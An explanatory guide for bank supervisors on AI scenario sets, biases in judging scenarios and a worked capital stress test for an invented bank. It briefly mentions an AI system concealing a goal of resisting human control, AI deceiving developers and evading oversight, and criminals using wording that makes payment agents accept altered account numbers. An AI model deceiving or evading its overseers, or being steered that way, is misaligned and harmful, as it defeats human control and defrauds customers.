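In 2027, two companies release agents that can handle a firm's supplier payments from invoice to transfer. Banks that don't offer the service lose business customers, so by 2028 most large banks offer it, nearly all using the same two models. In 2029, criminals discover wording that makes one model accept a changed account number on an invoice. The wording works at eleven banks in one weekend. On Monday the banks switch the agents off and find they have too few staff to process the payments by hand.

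Every step in the story has a cause that a reader can dispute, for example by arguing that business customers would not leave so quickly or that the banks would notice the fraud on Saturday. The supervisor can also ask now about quantities in the story, such as the share of banks that use the same model and the number of staff who could still do the work.

Good indicators take different values in different scenarios. The number of people who use chatbots is a poor one, because it rises in nearly all of them. For the axis of progress, Sarma and colleagues suggest two that would undermine the assumptions behind longer timelines: AI systems that complete software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. For the number of providers, the supervisor could track how far freely downloadable models lag behind the leading ones. The lag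 is about 18 months in Transformation Economy. For reliability, banks could report how often staff reverse an agent's payment.

Broader indicators are harder to interpret. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes five tests of whether AI still follows the pattern of earlier technologies. One test, which a supervisor could observe, is whether labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. Another is whether simple scaling models still predict AI performance, with abrupt failures of those predictions counting as evidence of a break from the pattern. But performance could fall short of a prediction or exceed it, and a sudden stall would call for very different preparations from a sudden leap.

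### The published sets

Most supervisors can build on existing scenarios. The British set is the most useful for financial supervisors because it covers economic effects as well as technology. Its first edition, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), had five axes and five scenarios. Experts wrote and reviewed it quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, but the Office did not publish it until April 2025. It left out any largely favourable future because most of the experts thought that governments would have to act to get one.

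For the 2026 edition, the Office made labour displacement a separate axis, rewrote all the evidence and replaced one of the grim scenarios with a brighter one, Augmented Growth. The scores range from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
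| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

(An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, so anyone who feeds the scores into a model should check them first.)

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, organisations keep AI under tight control, and few people lose their jobs. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, and the leading system hides its goal of resisting human control while it runs critical systems. The Office gives no probabilities for the scenarios and expects the future to mix elements of several.

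Even Slow Burn, the scenario with the mildest technological change, includes a financial shock. A market correction in 2028 reduces credit and business investment in Britain and forces many start-ups to close, though it does not cause a recession. A supervisor who drops this scenario because slow progress seems safe would therefore also drop its fall in AI shares. Open Frontier also has a correction in 2028, when cheap open models reduce the value of the leading developers.

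The other surprise is unemployment, which reaches recession levels in both Transformation Economy and Take-Off. In Transformation Economy, lost wages reduce spending and slow growth. In Take-Off, the economy grows as fast as in the post-war boom because investment and spending by asset owners make up for the lost wages. Ordinary recession scenarios assume that unemployment rises while output falls. A bank with many mortgages and few business loans could suffer badly in Take-Off despite the rapid growth.

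The Office intends its scenarios as a common baseline for departments to adapt. The Department of Health and Social Care, for example, assumed high capability and used only the three faster scenarios, because its strategic question was how the health system would deploy and govern advanced AI. This reduced the work, but plans tested only against those scenarios may rely on savings that won't come if AI is less capable than assumed.

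The OECD's set has a narrower purpose. Hobbs and colleagues describe only what AI can do, using nine indicators that range from language and creativity to robotics. In their four trajectories to 2030, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In eight variants, with names such as Forgetful AI and Digital-Only AI, one ability lags behind or runs ahead of the others. The variants are useful for studying jobs, since AI that excels on a computer but not in a robot would threaten accountants' jobs long before builders' jobs.

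*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Kerema and colleagues, 2026) used the four trajectories to describe where AI might stand in 2030. In the fastest, as the law firm Trowers & Hamlins summarises it, AI matches or surpasses people's cognitive performance in remote work. The trajectories do not cover who owns the AI, how many firms use it or what happens to wages, so a supervisor has to add those axes. The evidence also stops in October 2025. In the Progress Stalls trajectory, AI in 2030 needs a lot of human support to do tasks that take people hours. METR's 2026 time horizons suggest that, at least in software, a stall today would begin from a higher level than that.

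Economists have instead built scenarios by putting different assumptions into one model and calculating the results. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh divide all human work into tasks of differing complexity. In their model, machines take over the simple tasks first, then more complex ones. Wages depend on how fast this automation proceeds relative to the accumulation of capital. More capital, such as machines and buildings, makes the remaining human work more valuable, which raises wages. But if automation outpaces capital accumulation, too many workers crowd into too few tasks, and wages fall.

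Korinek and Suh compare a business-as-usual scenario with two in which machines can do every task, one after 20 years and the other after five. In their model, wages can rise forever if some tasks always remain too complex for machines, but they collapse if machines can eventually do every task, and may start to fall well before then. Because the model produces wages and output together, its figures are consistent with each other, which a narrative does not guarantee. A supervisor could therefore use it to check whether the wages in a narrative are compatible with its growth rate. However, the model was not designed for bank supervision, and it has no banks, loan defaults or agents that make mistakes.

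### AI 2027 and its grade

AI 2027 takes the opposite approach, telling one detailed story with dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in April 2025. It follows a fictional AI company almost month by month. In the story, AI automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. In one ending the developers slow down, and in the other they race on and lose control of their systems. Kokotajlo and Lifland said they were highly uncertain, but hoped the story would resemble reality closely enough to help people prepare.

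A single detailed narrative shows the order in which things might happen, which a set of short scenarios usually leaves vague. For example, if AI speeds up AI research inside a company before the public sees better products, a supervisor who watches only products will notice the speedup late. But a single narrative doesn't show how a plan would fare if events took a different course, and a vivid story may persuade readers more than its evidence warrants.

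Dates also make it possible to check the story. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened and found that progress on the quantitative measures had run at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo then calculated what would happen if that pace continued. AI 2027 appeared 21 months before the start of 2027 and 33 months before its end. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, which moves the leap from automated coding to superintelligence to between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected slower growth in computing power and research staff to delay it further, before any speed-up from AI that does AI research.

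The result depends on the averaging method. The 65 per cent comes from scores for categories of predictions. The individual predictions have a mean score of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports both figures but treats them as a worse indicator. At 84 per cent, the leap would end in mid-2028, a year earlier.

The grade is good evidence that the measured parts of AI progress in 2025 were slower than in the story. It is also evidence that they were not *much* slower, given how extreme the story is. It provides little evidence about the later chapters, in which AI takes over research and begins to deceive its developers, because none of the graded predictions concerned those events. Using a single figure for pace also requires assuming that events are following the same course as in the story, only at a different speed.

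Whether the grade supports the whole scenario depends on what rival scenarios predicted for 2025. If a scenario in which progress stalls in 2028 would have predicted the same test scores, those scores are not evidence for one over the other. The published sets do not allow this comparison, because the Office and the OECD describe 2030 and make few dated predictions for earlier years. The group that wrote AI 2027 also graded it. It is reassuring that the group published an unflattering figure, but an outside grader might have chosen different measures. AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview with Lifland, mentions a newer scenario from the group called AI 2040.

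### Errors and their signs

The most common error is to treat the middle scenario as the forecast. The labels often encourage this. Korinek and Suh call their 20-year case the baseline, and Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both assume that progress continues on current trends. A plan that budgets for the middle case and gives the others only a paragraph of "upside" and "downside" is a sign of this error. Sarma and colleagues warn against anchoring plans on comfortable futures that merely seem probable, and they note that preparations for a harder case often work in easier ones. A team can check whether it has used an outer scenario by asking what it would do next Monday if it knew that scenario was coming.

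Axes that depend on each other are harder to avoid. The Office's glossary says that axes should be independent, but its annex explains how the six affect one another. For instance, people trust secure systems with more autonomy, and more autonomy displaces more workers. One sign of this problem is a combination of scores that no scenario covers. In the table of scores, every scenario with a capability of 3 or more has an adoption of at least 4, yet the Office acknowledges that very capable AI could coexist with low adoption if laws, costs or habits stood in the way. This missing scenario would worry a bank supervisor, because criminals could use the best models while banks were still reviewing the contracts.

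A related mistake is to mix two axes in one list. *AI-Driven Productivity Scenarios* lists four futures for the G7 economies, called flat AI, US-led AI, multipolar AI and artificial general intelligence. The first and last describe how good AI becomes, while the middle two describe who leads. Artificial general intelligence could be US-led or multipolar, and the list doesn't show which the scenario assumes.

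Some sets contain scenarios that differ only in mood. One is called Harmony and another Storm, but banks lose about the same amount in both. Supervisors can check for this by showing a colleague only the figures for 2030, without the titles and adjectives. If the colleague cannot tell two scenarios apart, or would make the same decision for the same reasons in both, the two should be merged. The Office found a subtler version of the problem in its own work, where the title of a 2023 scenario about a disrupted workforce implied more disruption than its scores supported. The scenario had a score of only 3 for the use of AI, and the Office raised it to 5 in the new edition because job losses on that scale would require far more firms to adopt the technology.

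Finally, scenario writers often assume large changes in technology but little change in institutions. Both British editions deliberately leave out new government policy so that officials can add a policy and see what difference it makes. That is sensible, but it makes the scenarios unsuitable as forecasts. The first edition calls it implausible that the British government would do nothing before 2030. In Transformation Economy, half of the displaced workers find no new job, and the government introduces no new benefit, tax or retraining scheme in response. A bank supervisor who based loan-loss estimates on that scenario would probably set them too high.

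It is better to work through each scenario twice, once without a government response and once with the response that existing laws and budgets would allow, than to assume either that governments will do nothing or that they will step in promptly and competently. The difference between the two results shows how much the banks are relying on governments to act.

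## How scenarios affect the judgement of those who use them

Supervisors write scenarios to improve decisions, but scenarios can also mislead readers. Readers often find a scenario more believable as details are added, even though each detail makes it less probable.

### Why detail misleads

A reader who finds every step in a story convincing will probably find the whole story convincing too, even though each added step makes it less likely. The narrative about payment agents in the previous section had roughly five steps, from the release of the agents to the shortage of staff who could take over from them. If each step has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of all five is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. For a story with ten such steps, it is 11 per cent.

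Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, named the resulting error the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. They told 142 undergraduates about a woman called Linda, who had been outspoken and concerned about discrimination as a student, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second option was chosen by 85 per cent, though it can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

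One objection is that the students took "bank teller" to mean a teller who was *not* a feminist. When the experimenters changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57 per cent of a new group still rated the feminist teller as more likely. Misreading may therefore explain some of the errors, but probably not most.

The experiments on forecasting avoid this objection, because each participant saw only one version of the event. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14 per cent. The other group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations. Their average was 0.47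 per cent, more than three times as high, even though both events had to happen. Among 245 students, those asked about a flood that drowned over 1,000 people somewhere in North America estimated its probability at 2.2 per cent, and those asked about a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood estimated 3.1 per cent.

In both cases the longer version supplied a cause. In another of the experiments, 58 per cent of 115 students wrongly thought a man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. When the age and the heart attack belonged to two unrelated men, which removed the causal link, the error rate fell to 29 per cent. Scenario writers try hard to find causes or motives that are reasonable, fairly likely in themselves, and not the first thing a reader would have thought of, and stating one of these tended to raise the estimate.

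Charness, Karni and Levin (2009), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, repeated the Linda problem with small payments for correct answers. People committed the fallacy far less often, and less often still when they could consult each other. But someone reading a scenario at their desk usually has no money at stake and no shorter version to compare it with.

A danger can also be worth taking seriously when the story that illustrates it is improbable, because the same outcome can come about in other ways. If a payment system can fail in twenty independent ways, each with a probability of 5 per cent, the chance of at least one failure is 64 per cent, although no single way would look alarming. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who judge probability through scenarios tend to favour outcomes reached through one chain of likely steps over outcomes that can be reached by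 many unlikely routes. A supervisor can therefore overestimate the probability of a particular story while underestimating that of the outcome it describes.

### Imagining many branches

Writing more scenarios, an obvious remedy, can make probability judgements inconsistent. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes a test in which political experts considered the futures of Canada, where Quebec might secede, and of Japan. The possible outcomes excluded one another and covered every case, so their probabilities should have totalled 100 per cent. After the experts had worked through scenarios for the different outcomes, their totals came to well over 100. This is the *unpacking effect*, in which people give more probability in total to the separate parts of a category than to the category as a whole.

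The effect was strongest among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas, and weaker among the hedgehogs, who rely on one big theory. Foxes were otherwise the better forecasters. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, foxes who were surprised by events changed their beliefs by about 59 per cent of the amount that probability theory prescribed, compared with 19 per cent for hedgehogs. The openness that helped foxes learn from real events seems to have also led them to give imagined events too much weight.

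Suppose an official puts the chance of an AI-related failure that stops payments at several banks before 2030 at 10 per cent. Asked separately about the chance of such a failure from an outage at a provider, a cyber-attack, a faulty update and a court order against a model, the same official answers 5, 5, 4 and 4 per cent. If the causes don't overlap, these add up to 18 per cent. The first answer may have been too low because the official forgot about court orders, in which case the exercise helped. Or each cause may have seemed more likely once somebody had described it. Nobody can tell which happened from the two totals alone, but if the probabilities given to all possible futures add up to more than 100 per cent, some of them must be too high.

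### Experiments on scenario planning

The evidence for benefits is more limited. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three earlier experiments on whether scenario planning changes managers' judgement, and all three used students.

Two studies reached opposite conclusions about how scenarios affect confidence. Paul Schoemaker (1993) asked MBA students for ranges around their forecasts of quantities such as profit margins, and the ranges became wider after the students had used scenarios. Wider ranges are an improvement if the first ones were too narrow, as people's ranges usually are, but Schoemaker had no control group. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), who did have one, asked psychology undergraduates to forecast matters such as world population over five decades. Those who had read scenarios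 were more confident than those who had not. The MBA students knew their subjects better, which may explain the difference.

The third experiment was more favourable. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on whether the same facts are described as a gain or a loss. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. However, the students rated that quality themselves, and people who have just spent hours on a method may overrate its benefits.

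*Overcoming strategic persistence* reports a more objective measure, taken from a business game in which players could succeed only if they abandoned a strategy that had worked before. Analysing several scenarios helped them to switch because it strengthened their belief in a new strategy, though the effect depended on their earlier performance. A supervisor who has used the same kind of recession scenario for fifteen years is in a somewhat similar position to these players.

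Phadnis and colleagues ran one-day workshops at three American transport agencies on real investments in ports, railways and roads over a 30-year horizon. The practitioners who took part, including company executives and government planners, judged each investment before they saw any scenario. Each then read one scenario, discussed it in a group and judged the investments again. In the afternoon they heard how the investments had fared in the other scenarios and gave a final judgement.

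In the first workshop, participants changed 55 per cent of their judgements between the start and the end of the exercise, and in the second they changed nearly 70 per cent. But average confidence in the second workshop was 81.1 per cent at the start and 81.4 per cent at the end, so the scenarios had not made these experts more cautious overall.

The direction of the changes depended on the scenario each expert had read. When an investment did well in that scenario, 63 per cent of the changed judgements became more favourable, compared with 47 per cent across all investments. When it did badly, 69 per cent became less favourable, compared with 53 per cent overall. The experts themselves voted on which investments counted as doing well, so some agreement was likely anyway. Still, the pattern is a warning against relying on one scenario, as these experts did before lunch and as a bank board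 would if it read only AI 2027.

The third workshop produced the most encouraging result. For each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, its 27 experts chose among four strategies, ranging from specific projects (the least flexible) to a general allocation of funds (the most flexible). The share of answers favouring specific projects fell from 65 to 50 per cent. Under deep uncertainty, a supervisor would often want a move towards flexible plans.

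None of the workshops had a control group, however, and people who answer the same question twice change some of their answers even without seeing a scenario. The questionnaire in the third workshop also labelled which strategies were flexible, which may have hinted at the expected answer. The statistical test treated the 351 answers as independent, although they came from only 27 people. The shift may be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest.

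### Shell and the oil shock

Most companies that took up scenario planning had heard about Shell's experience with it but had not read any experiments. Pierre Wack, who had led the work at Shell, claimed in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985) that scenarios had prepared its managers, before the crisis of October 1973, for a sharp rise in the oil price. By his account, the scenarios changed the managers' assumptions about how the oil market worked, so they understood the shock sooner than their rivals and adapted faster. According to a survey that Phadnis and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of the Fortune 1000 companies reported using the method by 1981.

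Wack was judging his own team's work, and nobody can observe what Shell would have done without it. Even if his account is entirely accurate, it cannot establish how often the method works. If scenario planning helps companies through a crisis either 80 or 20 per cent of the time, a success at one randomly chosen company would favour the higher figure by four to one. But management writers chose Shell because it had succeeded, and with enough companies to pick from, they would have found a success at either rate.

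Researchers would need to count the failures too to estimate how often scenarios help, including the companies whose scenarios missed the crisis and those whose managers ignored a good warning. One field study found that firms which used scenarios grew faster and earned more, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that the causation may run the other way, since strong firms can better afford planners. *Scenario thinking*, a history of the method, challenges the idea that it helps managers overcome their biases.

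Shell's experience is still reasonable evidence that scenarios *can* influence decisions inside a large organisation. Shell also used them continually, whereas the experts in the American workshops had a single day. Supervisors who cite Shell to support an annual workshop are therefore relying on the success of a more demanding practice.

### Whether to attach probabilities

Scenario planners have long disagreed about whether each scenario should carry a probability. The British and OECD sets leave them out.

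There are good reasons not to assign probabilities to scenarios. A detailed narrative has almost no chance of coming true exactly as written, so it is unclear what giving it a probability of 15 per cent would mean. If four scenarios have probabilities of 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent, a busy board will plan for the first and forget the last, even if most of the losses are in the last. The probabilities may also be inaccurate. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but warned that using them as the main way to assess probabilities can be highly misleading.

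Supporters of attaching probabilities to scenarios reply that readers will assign their own anyway, and that unstated numbers are harder to challenge. Two officials may both call a scenario "plausible" when one means 5 per cent and the other means 40, and they may not notice the difference when they discuss it.

People who forecast in numbers, rather than with words such as "plausible", can also score their forecasts and learn from their mistakes. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* describes forecasting tournaments in which thousands of volunteers made over a million numerical forecasts about more than 500 events. The organisers used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened for each possible outcome. If an event occurs, somebody who gave it a 70 per cent chance scores 0.3² + 0.3², or 0.18, and somebody who said 50 per cent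 scores 0.5, which is worse.

The tournaments support using probabilities for questions that will soon have clear answers. One question, released in September 2011, was who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. A story about AI in 2030 has no such answer, and the supervisor would have made the decision long before anyone could grade the story.

So it makes more sense to attach probabilities to events within the scenarios. A supervisor can ask whether models from three or fewer companies will do most of the AI work in banks at the end of 2028, and score the answers. Supervisors can also assign probabilities to the eight combinations in the payments example, because these exclude one another and cover every case. But anyone who divides 100 per cent among only the five narratives chosen from them gives the other three combinations a probability of zero, probably without meaning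 to.

### Writers and underwriters

To get both vivid stories and sober estimates, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose in *Dark Speculation* that one group write narratives of AI catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters price them. They worry most about harms that no analyst has thought of, which cannot appear in any risk estimate.

The proposal is modelled on terrorism insurance. The US Treasury sends insurers descriptions of attacks that have never happened, such as a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and asks what they would have to pay out. An agency (a public body, a non-profit organisation or an insurer) would write a similarly specific story about AI, and underwriters would estimate how often such an event might occur and how much it would cost. The agency would combine their figures with estimates for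 harms that have already occurred, publish the result and repeat the process with a new story.

The expected annual loss from an imagined event is *λ* × *ξ*, where *λ* is its yearly frequency and *ξ* its average cost. An analyst who does not imagine catastrophes systematically still has a probability *π* of thinking of this one, so such analysts underestimate the loss by (1 − *π*) × *λ* × *ξ* on average. If the event has a frequency of 2 per cent a year and would cost 50 billion, the expected loss is 1 billion a year. If *π* is 30 per cent, the average underestimate is 700 million a year.

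Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the underwriters independent of the scenario writers because people who regularly invent disasters may come to overestimate them. Underwriters who took no part in the writing can read the story sceptically and give it a frequency close to zero. The model also allows for underwriters who share the writers' anxiety, in which case one inflated story could push the estimated risk past the level at which a regulator would delay or prohibit AI. An analyst who had never read the story would avoid this mistake.

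The separation protects against writers who believe their own stories, but not against the conjunction fallacy, because the underwriters still read every detail. The proposal favours "thick" narratives, which include many causes, and adding a cause raised the estimates in Istanbul. Expertise may not help much. When Tversky and Kahneman asked practising physicians to rank symptoms by probability, the physicians committed the fallacy in 91 per cent of cases on average. Adding up the prices of many stories could also inflate the total, as it did with Tetlock's experts, especially if the stories overlap.

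So far a mathematical argument supports the proposal, but a trial does not. The terrorism exercise is only a partial precedent because insurers are mainly asked to estimate losses. It suggests that they can estimate the damage from an imagined event, which is easier than judging how likely the event is. Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that their model treats disasters as independent, although one new method of attack could set off several. Publishing the stories could help criminals, and an AI system trying to evade control could learn from them which actions its overseers had prepared for.

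### Safeguards

The best-supported safeguard is to have people compare the whole story with its parts. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students which statement about Linda they would bet on, the error rate fell to 56 per cent. It fell to 36 per cent among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and rated the two statements side by side. Asking for numbers of cases ("how many out of 100?") instead of probabilities also reduces errors. Charness and colleagues found that payments and group discussion do too. These controlled experiments point the same way, but most participants were students solving puzzles with one right answer.

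A supervisor can use the Istanbul experiment to check experts' estimates. Half of the experts estimate the probability of the outcome alone ("payments stop at ten or more banks for a day before 2030"), and the other half estimate the probability that it happens as the narrative describes. If the second figure is higher, the estimates contradict each other and nobody should use either yet. There is strong evidence that this comparison can expose the error, but it does not reveal the right figure. Underwriters of AI catastrophe risk could use the same check.

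Requiring the probabilities of all the alternatives to total 100 per cent necessarily removes the inflation that Tetlock found. It is less clear that this makes the individual figures more accurate. The forecasting tournaments included the rule in their scenario training, which took less than an hour a year. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, says there is limited evidence that such teaching improves decisions and calls the tournaments' training a rare exception. But the scenario training also covered assumptions, driving forces and best and worst cases, so the rule's own contribution is unknown.

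The evidence for showing everyone several scenarios is moderate at best. The workshops suggest that it makes people less likely to fixate on a single story and may encourage flexible plans, but Tetlock's results suggest that it distorts their probability estimates. A sensible compromise is to collect the estimates before the workshop and use the scenarios afterwards to examine plans, though no experiment has compared that order with the reverse. The case for separating writers from underwriters also rests on reasoning alone.

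Supervisors could improve this evidence with little extra effort. If forty officials are due to attend a scenario workshop, twenty chosen at random could attend in the morning and the rest in the afternoon. All forty would judge the same set of plans at the start of the day and again at lunchtime. The afternoon group's results would show how much people's answers change without scenarios, a comparison the American workshops lacked.

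## Running a stress test: from an AI shock to a capital ratio

A capital stress test starts with an economic scenario and ends with an estimate of how much capital a bank would have left. Each calculation in between needs assumptions. Past recessions provide good evidence for most of these assumptions, but an AI shock could make some wrong, including those about which borrowers stop paying.

### From a narrative to a ratio

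Supervisors first turn the narrative into figures for the whole economy. In the earlier scenario, AI eliminates one office job in eight within two years. In an imaginary country with 30 million workers, 12 million of them in offices, that is 1.5 million jobs. If a third of the people affected soon find other work, a million stay unemployed, and the unemployment rate rises by about 3.3 percentage points, say from 5 to 8.3 per cent.

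The test also needs quarterly paths for output, house prices, interest rates and share prices. Economists normally produce these with a model of the economy so that the paths are consistent with one another. In most such models, output falls when unemployment jumps. For a future like Take-Off, in which both rise, the staff have to override the model and justify each path themselves.

Loss models then convert the paths into losses on loans. For each group of loans, the calculation is:

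*credit loss = exposure at default × probability of default × loss given default*

Exposure at default is what borrowers owe when they stop paying. It can be more than they owe today, because companies in trouble tend to draw on unused credit lines before they default. The probability of default is the share of this lending that goes bad during the test. Loss given default is the share of the bad lending that the bank never recovers.

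Suppose a borrower owes 240,000 on a house worth 300,000. House prices fall by 30 per cent, so the house fetches 210,000, and the forced sale costs 18,000. The bank recovers 192,000 and loses 48,000, which is 20 per cent of the loan. If prices had fallen by only 20 per cent, the loss would have been 7.5 per cent.

The bank also keeps earning interest and fees during the test, and what remains after running costs absorbs part of the losses. Finally, the staff recalculate the bank's risk-weighted assets, in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. Borrowers become riskier in a bad economy, so this total can rise even if the bank makes no new loans. The ratio is then:

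*CET1 ratio at the end = (starting CET1 capital + income − credit losses − trading losses) ÷ risk-weighted assets at the end*

Real tests also subtract taxes and dividends, and in many of them the supervisor judges the bank by its lowest ratio during the test instead of the final one. If the ratio falls below the standard, the supervisor can make the bank raise capital, stop paying dividends or reduce its risks.

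### An invented bank

All figures for the bank in this example are fictional. It has 14bn of CET1 capital and 100bn of risk-weighted assets, so its starting CET1 ratio is 14 per cent. The shock is the automation of office work described above, with a 30 per cent fall in house prices. "AI-exposed companies" here means firms whose products AI could replace, such as some software and outsourcing companies.

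| Source of loss | Exposure (bn) | Probability of default | Loss given default | Loss (bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-exposed companies | 8 | 25% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Unsecured lending to office workers | 10 | 15% | 80% | 1.20 |
| Mortgages | 80 | 4% | 20% | 0.64 |
| Other firms | 20 | 8% | 45% | 0.72 |
| Trading | | | | 0.60 |
| **Total** | | | | **4.16** |

The bank earns 2.5bn during the test, so its capital falls to 14 + 2.5 − 4.16 = 12.34bn. Its risk-weighted assets rise to 110bn, and the ratio ends at 11.2 per cent.

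The losses account for 1.7 percentage points of that 2.8-point fall. If risk-weighted assets had stayed at 100bn, the ratio would have been 12.3 per cent. The other 1.1 points come from existing loans that now count as riskier.

Mortgages are by far the largest exposure, yet they cause the smallest loss of the four types of lending. This result depends on two low percentages. If 12 per cent of mortgages default instead of 4, the mortgage loss triples to 1.92bn and the final capital ratio is about 10.1 per cent.

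### Defaults that nobody has observed

Loss models are fitted to data on past borrowers. In a typical recession, well-paid professionals are less likely than other workers to lose their jobs, those who do can usually expect to find similar work once the economy recovers, and many have savings. Lenders therefore have long records of high earners who kept paying their mortgages through recessions, but hardly any of high earners whose occupation permanently lost much of its value.

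A loss model that uses only the national unemployment rate hides this gap. Suppose each extra percentage point of unemployment adds half a point to the mortgage default rate. The 3.3-point rise in the scenario would then add about 1.7 points, whether the people who lost their jobs were waiters who rent or programmers with large mortgages.

It is better to build the figure from parts. Suppose that people in the affected occupations owe 40 per cent of the bank's mortgage debt, that a quarter of them lose their jobs, and that 40 per cent of those who lose their jobs stop paying. Ignoring other borrowers' defaults, 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.40 gives the 4 per cent in the table. The bank can look up the first number if it knows its borrowers' occupations, and the second comes from the scenario, but the third has no good historical counterpart.

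If 80 per cent of those who lose their jobs stop paying, mortgage defaults reach 8 per cent. Another 4 per cent of the mortgage debt could go bad because people who keep their jobs, or find new ones, have to accept much lower pay. Defaults would then total 12 per cent with the same number of jobs lost. The unemployment rate does not capture those pay cuts.

Losses may also come after the test ends. A dismissed accountant with redundancy pay and a year's savings might keep up mortgage payments for two years and default in the third. A two-year test would record no loss on that mortgage, so a low loss figure could mean either that the borrowers are safe or that the test ended too early.

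The amount lost on each mortgage may change too. If people in the affected occupations live in the same suburbs, many will try to sell at once while the most likely buyers are out of work. In the earlier house example, a 38 per cent fall in local prices, instead of 30 per cent, would raise the loss given default from 20 to 30 per cent.

The closest precedents are probably towns that lost their mine or main factory, where jobs and house prices collapsed together. Workers there generally had smaller mortgages than a software developer in a capital city. A supervisor could use these towns to check its estimate of loss given default, but they are less useful for predicting when a household that used to earn a high income will stop paying its mortgage.

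### Reporting a range

A single figure of 11.2 per cent would hide these gaps. The supervisor can instead show how far the ratio moves when each doubtful input changes, and what evidence supports that input.

| Change to the invented test | Evidence for the input | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 11.2% |
| Mortgage defaults 12%, not 4% | Weak for high earners who lose their occupation | 10.1% |
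| Loss on a defaulted mortgage 30%, not 20% | Good for national price falls, weaker for concentrated local ones | 10.9% |
| Defaults on unsecured loans to office workers 30%, not 15% | Weak, for the same reason as mortgages | 10.1% |
| Loss on failed AI-exposed companies 80%, not 50% | Weak where the main asset is software that AI has replaced | 10.7% |
| Income 1.5bn, not 2.5bn | Good: decades of bank accounts | 10.3% |
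| All five changes | | 6.6% |

Each change alone leaves the bank's capital ratio above 10 per cent. All five together take it below the 7 per cent standard used in the earlier example of two banks. Adding up the five separate effects would give a ratio of 7.2 per cent, just above the standard. The combined figure is lower because more mortgages default and each default costs more, and the formula multiplies the two.

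The range should also include good outcomes. If savings and unemployment benefits keep mortgage defaults to 2 per cent and defaults on unsecured loans to 8 per cent, the bank ends with a capital ratio of 12.0 per cent. The supervisor could then report a range from 6.6 to 12.0 per cent. Nobody has estimated the probability of either end, so the range is not a confidence interval and its midpoint has no special meaning.

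A board may find it easier to judge how wrong one input would have to be before the bank failed. With everything else as in the first table, mortgage defaults would have to reach 33 per cent to reduce the capital ratio to 7 per cent. If each default cost 30 per cent of the loan, the threshold would be 22 per cent. Both are far above the 12 per cent in the harsh case, so mortgage defaults alone would probably not cause this bank to fail. The supervisor should worry more about several adverse assumptions coming true together.

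### Disappointment and success

In the invented test, AI works, but banks could also lose money if it performs too poorly or earns too little to repay the people who financed it. According to National Mortgage News, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr argued in February 2026 that policymakers should prepare both for an AI bust that leaves investors with heavy losses and for adoption so rapid that it disrupts employment. He thought the economy was then closest to a milder path, in which AI gradually raises productivity without sweeping layoffs.

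In a *disappointment* shock, the prices of AI companies' shares and bonds fall. Data-centre builders cannot refinance their debts, and their suppliers lose orders. Households that owned the shares spend less, but most office workers, such as accountants, keep their jobs.

In a *success* shock, AI companies may prosper while the firms and workers they replace do not. Barr (2025), in *AI And Central Banking*, described a version in which AI remakes industries and creates firms with radically new business models. The Bank of England has already linked a sell-off in software shares in early 2026 to new AI models that made investors doubt whether software companies' businesses would last.

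Suppose that 5bn of the invented bank's 20bn of lending to other firms went to data-centre builders and their suppliers. In the disappointment case, 40 per cent of that lending defaults and the bank loses 60 per cent of the value of the defaulted loans. Trading losses are larger than under the other shock, but far fewer office workers default.

| Loss (bn) | Success | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|
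| AI-exposed companies | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Data-centre builders and suppliers | 0.18 | 1.20 |
| Remaining firms | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Unsecured lending to office workers | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| Mortgages | 0.64 | 0.24 |
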